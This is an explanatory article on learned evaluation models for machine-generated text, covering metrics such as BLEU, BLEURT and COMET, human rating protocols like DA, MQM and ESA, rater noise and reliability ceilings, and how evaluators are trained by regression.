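# Evaluation models trained to predict human ratings of generated content

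## What a learned evaluator is

A learned evaluator is a model trained on human ratings to score machine-generated text, images or speech. Researchers collect outputs, ask people how good each one is, and fit a model to predict the answers. The model can score new outputs that nobody has rated. Developers use the scores to compare systems, to decide whether a single translation or summary can be published without human review, and to train the systems themselves. Much of the public evidence comes from machine translation, because the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has for years released human ratings and run contests in predicting them.

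The evaluator is a function f(x, y, r) = s, where x is the input (a source sentence, an article, a question), y is the output and s is the score. The optional r is a reference, a human-written example of a good output for the same input. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) formulated the problem this way for English sentences in *BLEURT*. They trained a neural network on triples of a reference, a candidate sentence and a human rating to minimize the average squared difference between its predictions and the ratings. They had 5,360 rated examples to train on for WMT's 2017 contest and 147,691 for the 2019 contest.

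Learned evaluators differ in the inputs they take. COMET-22, a common baseline in translation research, takes the source, the translation and the reference. The related model CometKiwi takes only the source and the translation, a reference-free setting that translation researchers call quality estimation. Live use usually requires this setting because no one has written a reference for the new text. The WMT (2026) contest made references optional and announced that it would produce them by correcting machine translations or by synthetic generation, whereas earlier rounds had paid translators to write them from scratch.

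An evaluator is "learned", in the sense used here, if its parameters were fitted to human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, MetricX-25, whose developers fitted Google's general language model Gemma 3 12B to human scores from WMT contests between 2015 and 2023. A language model that is simply asked to rate a translation is a prompted judge instead. The model in *OPENLGAUGE* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2025) is a borderline case, because it was trained to score summaries, stories and dialogue using ratings from five larger language models. In use it behaves like a learned evaluator, but any link it has to human opinion comes through those five models.

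### Why people build them

Human ratings are slow to collect. *BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) noted that human evaluation of translations could take months and required labour that nobody could reuse. A team that changes its model daily cannot collect new ratings for each version.

Their remedy was a formula. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference and takes points off translations that are too short. *ROUGE* (2004) brought the idea to summaries, counting words and word sequences in common with summaries that people had written. A later formula, chrF, counts shared runs of characters. All three are overlap metrics, and they share a weakness that a made-up example shows quickly. Take this reference:

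- The board postponed its meeting until Friday.

Now compare two candidates:

- The directors put their meeting off to Friday.
- The board postponed its meeting until Monday.

The first candidate has the right meaning, but only three of its eight words appear in the reference, and no two-word sequence does. The second gives the wrong day for the meeting but matches six words out of seven. Sellam and Parikh (2020) write in *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT* that overlap metrics unfairly favour candidates that resemble the reference on the surface and penalise paraphrases.

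How much this matters depends on the material. Kartáč and colleagues measured the correlation between metrics and human ratings on two sets of news summaries. Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that is high when two lists of scores rise and fall together and near 0 when one doesn't help predict the other. ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, reached 0.34 on one set and −0.01 on the other, while GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, reached 0.74 and 0.54. Overlap metrics do have advantages, since they cost almost nothing to run, need no training data and give the same answer every time. Sellam and Parikh concede that they can be very accurate when each output has several references.

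### From BLEU to prompted judges

| Kind | Examples | Where the score comes from | Fitted to human ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap metric | BLEU, ROUGE, chrF | Words or characters in common with a reference | No |
| Embedding-similarity metric | BERTScore, YiSi-1 | Closeness of word vectors in the output and the reference | No |
| Learned evaluator | BEER, ADEM, RUSE, BLEURT, COMET | A model's prediction of how people would rate the output | Yes |
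| Reward model | Models that guide the training of chatbots | Usually, a model's prediction of which of two outputs people would choose | Yes |
| Prompted judge | GEMBA | A general language model's answer to a request for a score | Not for this purpose |

BEER, ADEM and RUSE were among the earliest learned evaluators. BEER scored translations by combining hand-designed features, such as matching character sequences, with weights fitted to human judgements. In 2017, ADEM applied the approach to dialogue. It used the conversation so far and a reference reply to predict the score people would give a candidate reply. RUSE turned the candidate text and its reference into one vector each and trained a small network to predict the rating from these vectors.

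Later metrics used language models such as BERT, which represent each word by a vector that depends on the words around it. BERTScore pairs words in the candidate with words in the reference by the similarity of these vectors, then computes how much of each sentence matches the other. YiSi-1 works similarly and gives rarer words more weight. These metrics treat "postponed" and "put off" as similar, but they also treat "Friday" and "Monday" as similar. This problem has persisted through several generations of metrics. In the manual checks for *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project covering 1,600 languages, people gave low marks to sentences in which only the key word was mistranslated. Automatic metrics scored these sentences much higher than expected because almost everything else was correct.

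Sellam and colleagues' results on WMT's 2018 data roughly separate the contribution of the ratings from that of the better vectors. They report Kendall's tau, a correlation computed from rank order, here multiplied by 100. Sentence-level BLEU averaged 22.8 and RUSE 28.6, so fitting to ratings helped. But BERTScore, which uses no ratings, reached 32.9 with a strong language model. BLEURT, which starts from BERT and then learns from ratings, reached 35.6. Most of BLEURT's gain over RUSE was therefore available without rating data. COMET used the same approach across many languages and added the source text as an input.

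Researchers developed reward models alongside these metrics, in work on training generators from human feedback. People typically pick the better of two outputs, and the model learns to give the chosen one a higher score. A training algorithm then changes the generator so that its outputs score higher. A reward model is technically a learned evaluator like any other, and its name refers to this use in training.

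Prompted judges were the last kind of evaluator to appear. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) lists GEMBA, from 2023, as an early case. Its developers asked GPT models for a quality score, and a later version asked for a list of errors and their severity. By 2026 this kind of evaluator led the field in translation. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces contest results in which Gemini 3.6 Flash reached a correlation of 0.74 with human judgments of differences between single translations, against 0.61 for COMET-22 and 0.60 for chrF. This is weak evidence about learned evaluators as a class, because it compares a new language model with a learned evaluator whose main training ratings date from 2017 to 2019.

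### Four outputs, scored twice

Suppose two translation systems, A and B, translate the same two sentences, and people and an evaluator each score the results from 0 to 100.

| Output | Human score | Evaluator score |
|---|---|---|
| A, sentence 1 | 90 | 78 |
| B, sentence 1 | 60 | 82 |
| A, sentence 2 | 70 | 84 |
| B, sentence 2 | 50 | 60 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.53, so the scores tend to rise together, but only loosely. At the system level, which means averaging over everything a system produced, people give A 80 and B 55, and the evaluator gives A 81 and B 71, so it correctly ranks A above B. At the segment level, which means one output (a sentence or short passage) at a time, the evaluator ranks A and B in the wrong order on sentence 1.

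The same scores give poor results in other uses. If a company publishes every translation that the evaluator scores at 80 or more, it publishes the two that people scored 60 and 70 and holds back the one they scored 90. If it keeps whichever translation of each sentence the evaluator scores higher, the average human score is 65, compared with 67.5 on average for choosing at random and 80 for always using A. I chose these numbers to make the point, but real evaluators also serve some uses better than others, to a lesser degree.

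### Comparing, accepting and selecting

Comparing generators is the use least affected by an evaluator's random errors, because averaging cancels them. An evaluator that typically misses by 20 points on one output, in either direction and independently each time, misses by about 1 point on the average of 400 outputs (20 divided by the square root of 400). An evaluator can therefore be much better at comparing systems than at comparing single outputs. Lavie and colleagues found that, across 14 language pairs in the 2025 WMT contest, GPT-4.1 prompted as a judge was the best evaluator for comparing systems. It put 85% of pairs of systems in the same order as people did, compared with 78% for chrF, a character-counting formula. On pairs of translations of the same text, GPT-4.1 agreed with people 49% of the time and chrF 55%, on a measure that also counts ties.

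Averaging does not remove errors that all go in the same direction. Some translation systems generate many candidates and keep the one that an automatic metric scores highest, so their scores overstate their quality. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns of this bias and defers to the human ranking that was to follow. When Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that choose their output this way, COMET-22's agreement with the human ranking rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while chrF's stayed at 0.79.

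Accepting or rejecting single outputs is harder for an evaluator, because its errors can't average out and its scores must also be at the right level. Adding 15 points to every evaluator score in the table above changes neither the correlation nor the order of the systems, but three of the four translations then pass a threshold of 80, up from two. In 2026 WMT opened a contest devoted to this use, in which entrants had to identify translations that could be published with no further human work. WMT (2026) counted a translation as error-free if human annotators gave it at least 85 and marked no errors in it, and told entrants not to apply that threshold to scores from other sources without checking.

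In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe a prompted judge they entered at WMT in a year when the rating protocol had changed. A cut-off tuned on the 2025 ratings might be wrong for the new ones, and they could not know by how much. They therefore looked for settings whose results stayed nearly level across a range of cut-offs, instead of those with the best peak result on old data. This meant giving up a little accuracy on the old ratings to reduce the risk of doing badly on the new ones.

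Using the scores to select outputs or train a generator is harder still. The candidates come from one model and answer one input, so they are often close in quality, and the evaluator's errors can easily exceed the differences it has to detect. Choosing the highest score also favours candidates that the evaluator has overrated. If four equally good candidates have scoring errors of −6, −1, +2 and +9, the last is chosen, and its apparent gain of 9 points is entirely error. Training repeats this selection many thousands of times and changes the generator as it goes. The score can then keep rising after human-judged quality has stopped improving, which is called over-optimisation.

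One project may use learned evaluators for more than one purpose. Gowda (2026) compressed a translation model to reduce the resources it needs to run, compared versions with MetricX-24, and checked the results with a version of CometKiwi. Gowda also used a third evaluator, Cometoid, to pick the best of four translations, which improved the compressed systems' results on WMT's 2025 test set. Using different evaluators for selection and comparison is sensible, though evaluators fitted to similar ratings may share some errors.

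### Unfamiliar material

Using a learned evaluator assumes that the outputs it scores resemble those it was trained on. The range of material in its training ratings is its training distribution, and a gap between that and the material it scores is distribution shift. Sellam and colleagues distinguish two sources of shift. The subject matter or style may differ, as when an evaluator trained on ratings of news is used on another kind of text. The generators may also have improved. An evaluator trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to tell the best systems of 2019 apart, because its training data included few outputs that good.

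Learned metrics do not always fail on text unlike their training data. *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) reports that MetricX and COMET agreed with human judgments better than BLEU and chrF++ did, although the ratings used to train them included no Esperanto. The learned metrics did much worse on literary translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers who agreed with one another usually preferred the human translation, while the metrics scored the machine translation higher. Averaged over paragraphs, the rank correlation with readers' choices was −0.08 for MetricX and −0.32 for CometKiwi. The scarcity of fiction in the training ratings cannot fully explain this result, because a prompted judge built for literary text, which was not trained on such ratings, also had a negative correlation, at −0.12.

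## Collecting human ratings to train on

A learned evaluator learns its raters' mistakes as well as their good judgement, so its quality depends heavily on what developers ask people, which people they ask and how they let them answer.

### One question or several

Translation researchers traditionally asked raters to score adequacy, which is how much of the source text's meaning survives in the translation, and fluency, which is how natural the translation sounds to a native speaker. WMT used both in 2006, on five-point scales, and a year later its organisers found that the two scores were highly correlated. According to Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?*, researchers took this as a reason to merge them into a single overall score. Ratings of other kinds of text are also correlated. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for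 NLG* (2017) reports a correlation of 0.81 between naturalness and quality ratings.

A system could write excellent English that has nothing to do with the source, so Graham and colleagues collected adequacy and fluency ratings in separate sessions and used fluency only to break ties between equally adequate systems. People who rate summaries usually answer several questions too. SummEval, a widely used set of rated news summaries, has separate scores for coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. An evaluator trained on separate scores can identify what is wrong with an output, but every extra question takes time that raters could spend rating more outputs.

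### Crowd workers and professionals

Crowdsourced ratings are cheap. Graham and colleagues paid 50 cents for 100 fluency ratings and 90 cents for 100 adequacy ratings, and workers needed to know only the target language because they compared each translation with a reference. The ratings put Spanish and English systems from WMT's 2012 contest in the same order as WMT's own raters had. But much of the work was unusable. For adequacy in Spanish-to-English translation, only 192 of 543 batches came from workers who passed the quality checks. Raising the pay to a dollar or more per batch made this worse because it attracted people who clicked through as fast as they could.

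Later evidence is less favourable to crowd workers. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators rate the same WMT 2020 translations on the same scale, from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the professionals scored both human translations above all eight machine translations, while the crowd workers put a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh. For English to German, professionals ranked a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as heavily as they could above every machine translation, but crowd workers ranked it below two of them. The crowd's average scores for the ten Chinese-to-English translations were within 0.28 points of each other, so some of the difference in ranking may be noise. But Freitag and colleagues also see a bias among crowd workers towards literal translations,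 which are easier to check. An evaluator trained on such ratings could learn the same bias.

These results are compatible if the crowd can tell bad translations from good ones but not good ones from very good ones. Freitag and colleagues similarly suggest that inexperienced raters give a useful signal when translations are poor, but that it risks disappearing as translations improve. Since generators keep improving, ratings from untrained people are probably less useful now than they were in 2012.

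### Choices, short scales and long scales

From 2008 to 2016, WMT mainly asked people to rank competing translations, a task much like the comparisons used to train reward models. Raters who rank don't have to decide what a 3 or a 70 means, and a strict rater's rankings are as usable as a lenient one's. But a ranking doesn't record how much better one translation is, or whether either is good. Raters also contradict each other. *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Mathur and Baldwin, 2015) describes two Czech-to-English translations that raters compared 12 times. Four judgements favoured one, two favoured the other, and six were ties.

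A scale from 1 to 5 records absolute quality only coarsely, so two translations that both deserve a 4 may differ noticeably. WMT switched to scores from 0 to 100 in 2017. Three protocols have since supplied most of the ratings that developers use to train translation evaluators.

### DA, MQM and ESA

In **direct assessment (DA)**, raters give each output one overall score. In Graham and colleagues' version, the rater sees a reference in grey and a machine translation in black, and moves a slider to show how well the black text expresses the meaning of the grey text. The slider has marks at the quarter points but no numbers, and the software records a value from 0 to 100. Raters can't return to a translation they have already scored.

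Each batch of 100 items contains 70 machine translations and 30 control items. The control items are ten human references, ten repeats, and ten copies of machine translations damaged by deleting a phrase. A reliable worker should score the damaged copies lower than the originals, by a margin larger than the variation in their scores for repeated items. A statistical test checks this for each worker, who can pass without agreeing with an expert. WMT has since changed the details, and in 2022 it added descriptions of the quality levels to the scale.

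**Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)** builds the score from errors. Freitag and colleagues set out the version that WMT adopted:

1. The annotator reads the segment in its document and highlights every error, or the five worst if there are more.
2. Each error gets a category, such as mistranslation, grammar or punctuation.
3. Each error also gets a severity. Major means a real error of translation or grammar, minor means a small imperfection, and neutral means a matter of taste.
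4. Software adds up the weights: 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 0 for neutral. A segment too garbled to annotate gets 25.

Suppose the source means "The board postponed its meeting until Friday," and the translation is "The board postponed it's meeting untill Monday." The two misspellings are minor errors and the wrong day is a major one, so the score is 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. Lower is better, and WMT often writes the result as −7.

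Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and telling them apart, not to match how bad a single sentence seems to a reader. The sum also grows with length, so a paragraph with two sentences like the one above scores 14 although it is no worse per sentence.

**Error Span Annotation (ESA)** (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) keeps MQM's error highlighting but drops its error categories. The annotator marks each error as minor or major, uses a special tag for missing content, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. The guidelines describe four points on the scale, which are no meaning preserved (0), some (33), most (66), and perfect meaning and grammar (100). Annotators choose the score themselves rather than calculating it from the marks. In one of the paper's examples, a German translation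 uses the wrong verb for "enter", which also makes the auxiliary verb wrong. The annotator marked both words and gave the sentence 70, whereas MQM's formula would have counted the mistake twice.

Kocmi and colleagues collected both error marks and scores, so they could check MQM's weights. The weighted sum of errors that best tracked the annotators' scores counted a major error as 4.8 minor ones, close to MQM's 5.

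The protocols differ in who does the rating and how much data exists, as Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, explain in their account of the data available for training MetricX-25:

| | DA | MQM | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors marked | None | Location, category, severity | Location, severity |
| Score | Rater's own, 0 to 100 | Sum of error weights, 0 is best | Rater's own, 0 to 100 |
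| Raters | Mostly non-experts | Professional translators | Experts, but without MQM training |
| WMT data by 2024 | 2015 to 2023, nearly 50 language pairs | From 2020, seven language pairs | 2024 only |

MQM offers more expert judgements for far fewer languages. The kind of rating used for training affects how the evaluator performs. In tests on WMT's 2024 data, Juraska and colleagues found that a model trained only on DA scores agreed with MQM annotators on 50.4% of English-to-German comparisons, while one trained only on MQM scores agreed on 54.7%. Across the languages with ESA ratings, the DA-trained model was ahead by half a point.

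Kocmi and colleagues compared ESA and MQM on English-to-German output from 12 systems and one human translator. Both protocols put 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier, high-quality MQM campaign, and the typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment for ESA against 49 for MQM. Scores from two ESA teams correlated at 0.48, and scores from two MQM teams at 0.28. This comparison favors ESA because its teams used the same interface, whereas one of the MQM teams had worked earlier with different software and marked more than six times as many errors per segment. ESA's savings in time and training are therefore better established than its advantage in agreement.

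WMT now uses ESA for most languages. In its 2025 evaluation contest, Lavie and colleagues used ESA ratings for 14 language pairs and MQM ratings for two. Each translation rated with ESA was judged twice. The raters worked only on the half of the source texts that systems had translated most differently. This avoids spending money on rating near-identical outputs, but the rated translations are not a random sample of the systems' output.

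In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) changed the protocol again by showing several translations of the same document side by side. They also restricted scores to multiples of five, with a description for each band. With three translations on the screen, professional translators took 54 seconds per segment instead of 78, and the average gap between two annotators' scores fell from 20 points to 17. Graham and colleagues had insisted on one translation per screen because a translation can get a lower score when it appears next to a good one. Zouhar and colleagues found this effect, but it was very small.

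In their results, all ten systems scored between 5 and 11 points higher when annotators saw two translations at a time than when they saw one, though the ranking of the systems changed little. An evaluator trained on a pool of both sets of ratings, with no label to distinguish them, would treat two different scales as one. MetricX-25 handles a similar problem with DA and MQM scores by including the score type in its input.

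### How far raters agree

Agreement on single translations is low under every protocol. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Agreement between people was well below this for MQM scores on WMT's 2023 data, and below it for nearly all languages and types of text in the 2025 ESA data. In a separate MQM collection covering 70 language pairs, agreement on English to Hindi and English to Thai was near zero or negative. Almaghout and colleagues concede that 0.667 may be unrealistic for such a subjective task.

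Much of the disagreement between annotators is over minor errors. Pairs of MQM annotators scored 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. This disagreement will matter more over time, because the best systems increasingly differ in their minor errors.

High agreement can also be misleading. In the ESA data, alpha was highest for English to Egyptian Arabic, at above 0.90. But about 60% of those translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and annotators had instructions to give zero to anything in the wrong variety. Their agreement about which variety they were reading is little evidence of how well they would agree on the quality of real Egyptian Arabic translations.

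### Normalising and averaging

Some disagreement comes from strictness. Freitag and colleagues gave six professionals similar amounts of work from the same Chinese-to-English systems, and their average MQM scores ranged from 3.5 to 6.3. The usual correction for DA is z-normalisation, which subtracts a rater's mean from each of that rater's scores and divides by the rater's standard deviation:

z = (score − rater's mean) / rater's standard deviation

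If one rater gives three translations 90, 80 and 70, and another gives them 60, 40 and 20, the means are 80 and 40 and the standard deviations are 10 and 20. Subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by their standard deviation turns both sets into 1, 0 and −1, because the raters agreed on the order of the translations and the relative gaps between them.

The method relies on every rater scoring a similar mix of translations. If a rater got only good ones, their scores would still average zero after normalisation. Graham and colleagues therefore put roughly equal numbers of translations from each system in every batch. Normalisation also discards the absolute level, since a z-score of 0 means "typical for this rater" and not "good enough to publish". MetricX-25's developers trained it first on z-normalised DA scores averaged for each segment, and then on raw DA scores together with MQM.

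Averaging over several raters reduces the random part of their disagreement. Graham and colleagues (2015) measured how quickly this happens as raters are added. They collected 40 ratings from crowd workers for each of 280 Spanish-to-English translations, then repeated the exercise and compared the two sets of averages. The correlation between the two sets is called the reliability of the ratings.

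| Ratings averaged per translation | Reliability | Highest correlation a perfect evaluator could expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The reliabilities closely follow a standard formula, nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rating and n is the number of ratings averaged. With r = 0.41, the formula predicts 0.58 for two ratings and 0.91 for fifteen. A small pilot with two ratings per output is therefore enough to estimate roughly how many raters a project needs.

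### How noise lowers the measured correlation

The last column of the table is the square root of the reliability. To see why, write each rating as R = T + E, where T is the noise-free rating and E is random error. Let S be the evaluator's score. If E is unrelated to both T and S, it adds to the variance of the ratings but not to their covariance with S. It follows that

observed correlation = correlation with T × √reliability

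because the reliability is the share of the ratings' variance that comes from T. An evaluator whose correlation with the noise-free ratings is 0.80, tested on ratings with a reliability of 0.50, will show a correlation of 0.80 × 0.71 = 0.57. Even a perfect evaluator would show only 0.71.

Few projects can afford to collect every rating twice. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) instead split its 25 image raters at random into groups of 12 and 13 and compared the groups' average ratings. It repeated the split 20 times and corrected for the smaller group size to estimate the full panel's reliability. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the ceiling for data in which some items get noisier ratings than others, and demonstrates the method on speech quality.

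The ceiling that noisy ratings place on correlation helps to distinguish a poor evaluator from poor data. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's predictions of how safe places look had a correlation of only 0.26 with people's ratings. A single rating had a reliability of just 0.14, but the images had about seven ratings each on average, which put the ceiling at 0.74. The model reached only about 35% of that ceiling, so noise in the ratings explains only part of the low correlation.

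Because single ratings are noisy, an evaluator can also agree with people better than people agree with each other and still be far from perfect. Developers often report this as if it were a superhuman result. Two single ratings in the table above have a correlation of 0.41, and a perfect evaluator would have a correlation of 0.64 with single ratings, so an evaluator at 0.50 would fall between the two. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) makes this argument about essay marking, where agreement between two human markers understates how well a model can agree with their average, and understates it more when the markers are noisier.

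Noisy ratings do less harm in training than in testing. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average rating, so independent rating errors make its predictions less precise without biasing them, and more training examples can offset the lost precision. With a fixed budget, it is usually sensible to train on many outputs with one or two ratings each and save repeated ratings for the test set.

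All of this depends on the rating errors being independent, and they often aren't. If one strict annotator rates a whole document, the ratings for that document will all tend to be too low. If most raters prefer literal translations, adding more raters makes the ratings more reliable but doesn't reduce the bias. An evaluator trained on those ratings may acquire the same bias, and its measured agreement with the raters will then be too high instead of too low.

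### Where people truly differ

The formula also treats every disagreement as error. Suppose five people rate one summary 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, and another 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3, so an evaluator trained on averages will learn to score them equally. But the first summary might suit experts and baffle everyone else, which a publisher would want to know.

Asking the same person to rate something again can help separate real differences of opinion from noise, since a real difference should persist. The evidence from translation is mixed. When Kocmi and colleagues had ESA annotators redo their work after two months, the correlation with their own earlier scores was 0.40, no higher than the 0.48 between different teams, which suggests noise. Zouhar and colleagues repeated some translations within the same task and found that annotators differed from themselves by 8 to 14 points on average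 and from each other by 17 to 20. Annotators may have been more consistent with themselves partly because they remembered their earlier scores.

In other tasks, a small panel can miss the majority view. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites a project that collected 100 judgements per example on whether one sentence follows from another. In the subsets the project examined, the majority answer differed from the original label for 25% of examples in one dataset and 32% in another.

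Lyu and colleagues trained a system to predict the whole spread of ratings instead of the average. They started with a model prompted to act as a judge and took the probability it gave to each possible rating. They then trained a small component that adjusts the model's internal state at one layer, and the rest of the model, which stays unchanged, produces new probabilities. The training data are individual ratings, and on ordered scales, training penalizes a prediction more the further it falls from the rating the person chose.

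Across 14 sets of ratings, including SummEval's, the average distance between predicted and actual spreads fell from 0.565 to 0.352, where 0 means identical. Most of that gain is possible with less effort, since the best method that only rescaled the judge's output probabilities reached 0.377. The correlation with people's average scores also improved, from 0.449 to 0.579. But the "actual" spread is itself an estimate, and it can be badly off when only a few people rated each item. Developers who want to try this need a dataset that keeps the individual ratings, not only the averages.

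## Training an evaluator to predict a score

Most developers train an evaluator by regression, which means fitting a model so that the number it outputs comes close to the number people gave. There are too few ratings to teach a model a language from scratch. Developers therefore start with a pretrained language model, which has already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, and adapt it in three steps:

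1. The language model processes the texts and produces a vector v, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents them.
2. A linear layer turns the vector into a predicted score, ŷ = w · v + b, where w holds one weight for each number in v and b is a constant.
3. A training algorithm compares the predictions with the human ratings y and adjusts w, b and the language model's own parameters to reduce the average squared error over the N rated examples:

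L = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

BLEURT follows this recipe almost exactly. Its input is the reference followed by the candidate, and v is the vector that BERT computes for a special marker at the start of the input.

### One training step

Suppose v has only two numbers, (2, 1), and represents a translation that people rated 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The current weights are (0.3, 0.1) and b is 0.1. The predicted score is 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.80, which is 0.40 too high, and the squared error is 0.16.

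The algorithm then computes the gradient, which is how fast the squared error changes with each parameter. For the weights it is 2(ŷ − y)v = 0.8 × (2, 1) = (1.6, 0.8), and for b it is 0.8. The algorithm multiplies each gradient by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the parameter. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become (0.22, 0.06) and b becomes 0.06. The new prediction is 0.56, and the squared error falls to about 0.026.

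Training also changes the language model. The gradient for v is 2(ŷ − y)w = (0.24, 0.08), and the algorithm carries it back through the model's layers, so the ratings affect how the model represents text as well as how the last layer uses that representation. Real training takes much smaller steps, each averaged over several examples. BLEURT's training used 32 examples per step and a learning rate of 0.00001.

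Squared error can give a few careless ratings a lot of influence, because an error of 0.4 adds sixteen times as much to the loss as an error of 0.1. It also pulls predictions towards the middle. If raters were equally likely to have given a text 0.9 or 0.5, and nothing in the text shows which, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 0.7. A publisher who accepts only texts with predicted scores above 0.85 may then reject almost all of them.

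### How COMET combines three texts

BLEURT puts the reference and the candidate into one input, so BERT can relate the words of one directly to the words of the other. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, kept the texts apart and added the source. Their regression model computes a score as follows:

1. An encoder called XLM-RoBERTa, pretrained on many languages, processes the source, the translation and the reference separately. It produces a vector for each token (a word or part of a word).
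2. Each of the encoder's layers has its own vector for the token. COMET takes a weighted average of them, with weights set in training.
3. Averaging over all the tokens gives one vector per text: s for the source, h for the translation and r for the reference.
4. COMET joins six vectors into one: x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, and the bars mean taking the size of each difference.
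5. A small neural network turns x into a score.

If the translation's vector h is (0.9, 0.2) and the reference's vector r is (0.8, 0.7), their elementwise product is (0.72, 0.14) and their absolute difference is (0.1, 0.5). The 0.5 shows that the translation and the reference are far apart in the second dimension. The network could in principle learn to compute the product and difference from h and r, but supplying them directly leaves less for it to learn from a limited number of ratings.

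The vector s appears in x only in combination with h. When Rei and colleagues added s as a seventh vector, Kendall's tau improved for only 8 of 18 language pairs, and by an average of 0.0009 in those 8. The combinations of source and translation are more useful. In a version of COMET trained on comparisons instead of scores, including the source raised tau by 0.02 to 0.05 for translation out of English and by 0.11 to 0.16 for translation into English. The second gain probably overstates the value of the source, because the version without the source was trained without any English text.

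The small network starts with random weights, so its first errors are little help in correcting the encoder. To protect what the encoder learned in pretraining, Rei and colleagues kept it fixed for the first pass through the data, then trained everything together with a lower learning rate for the encoder. This approach is still in use. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025) describes 18 evaluators with the same basic design, whose encoders stayed fixed for the first 0.3 of a pass.

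Rei and colleagues trained one regression model on 173,000 translations, labelled by how much editing each had needed, and another on only 12,000 customer-support translations with MQM scores. The two models performed about equally well for most language pairs out of English. A modest number of detailed annotations can therefore be very useful, although the smaller set also covered twelve language pairs while the larger covered four, which may have helped.

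Processing the texts separately saves computation when a developer compares many translations of the same sentence, because the source and reference vectors are computed only once. However, each sentence is reduced to the average of its token vectors. In a 20-token sentence, replacing "Friday" with "Monday" directly changes only a twentieth of that average, though it also changes the vectors of the surrounding tokens. Later evaluators such as xCOMET and MetricX combine the texts into a single input, as BLEURT does.

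### BLEURT's altered sentences

Sellam and colleagues worried that a model trained on only a few thousand ratings would do badly on anything unfamiliar. They therefore added a stage between BERT's ordinary pretraining and the training on ratings. It used 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia text, from which software made about 6.5 million altered versions in three ways:

- **Filling gaps.** The software hid some words and BERT guessed replacements. "The board postponed its meeting until Friday" might become "The board postponed its decision until Friday."
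- **Translating back and forth.** A translation model turned the sentence into another language and back, which usually gives a paraphrase and sometimes a realistic mistake.
- **Dropping words.** About 30% of the altered sentences also had a version with words missing at random, to imitate outputs that break off or leave things out.

Because these pairs had no human ratings, BLEURT learned to predict nine signals that software could compute for each pair. Three were the BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore scores. Four were translation models' estimates of the probability that a round trip through French or German would turn one sentence into the other, one for each language and direction. Another was a classifier's estimate of whether the original sentence implied the altered version, contradicted it or did neither. The last was whether the alteration came from back-translation or gap-filling. A separate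 linear layer predicted each signal from the same vector, and the training loss was a weighted sum of the errors on all nine. BLEURT was then trained on human ratings, with a new linear layer to predict the score.

Sellam and colleagues compared models with and without this stage, using a smaller and a larger version of BERT. The results are average Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100:

| Test year | Ratings available | Smaller model, without | Smaller model, with | Larger model, without | Larger model, with |
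|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,360 | 56.8 | 61.0 | 59.8 | 62.5 |
| 2018 | 9,492 | 33.6 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 35.6 |
| 2019 | 147,691 | 32.3 | 33.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 |

The smaller model with the extra stage beat the larger one without it in all three years. Sellam and colleagues attribute the bigger gain in 2017 to the shortage of ratings that year. The shortage probably contributed, but the 2018 and 2019 test ratings were also noisier, which would shrink any gain. As a share of the original correlation, the larger model's gain fell from 4.5% to 3.2% and then 1.8%, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The extra stage also helped when the test translations were better than those in the training data.

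Pretraining on BERTScore, the implication classifier or the round-trip probabilities improved the results for 2017, while pretraining on BLEU and ROUGE made them worse. Evidently, pretraining on an automatically computed label that tracks human opinion poorly can make an evaluator worse, even when later training uses real ratings.

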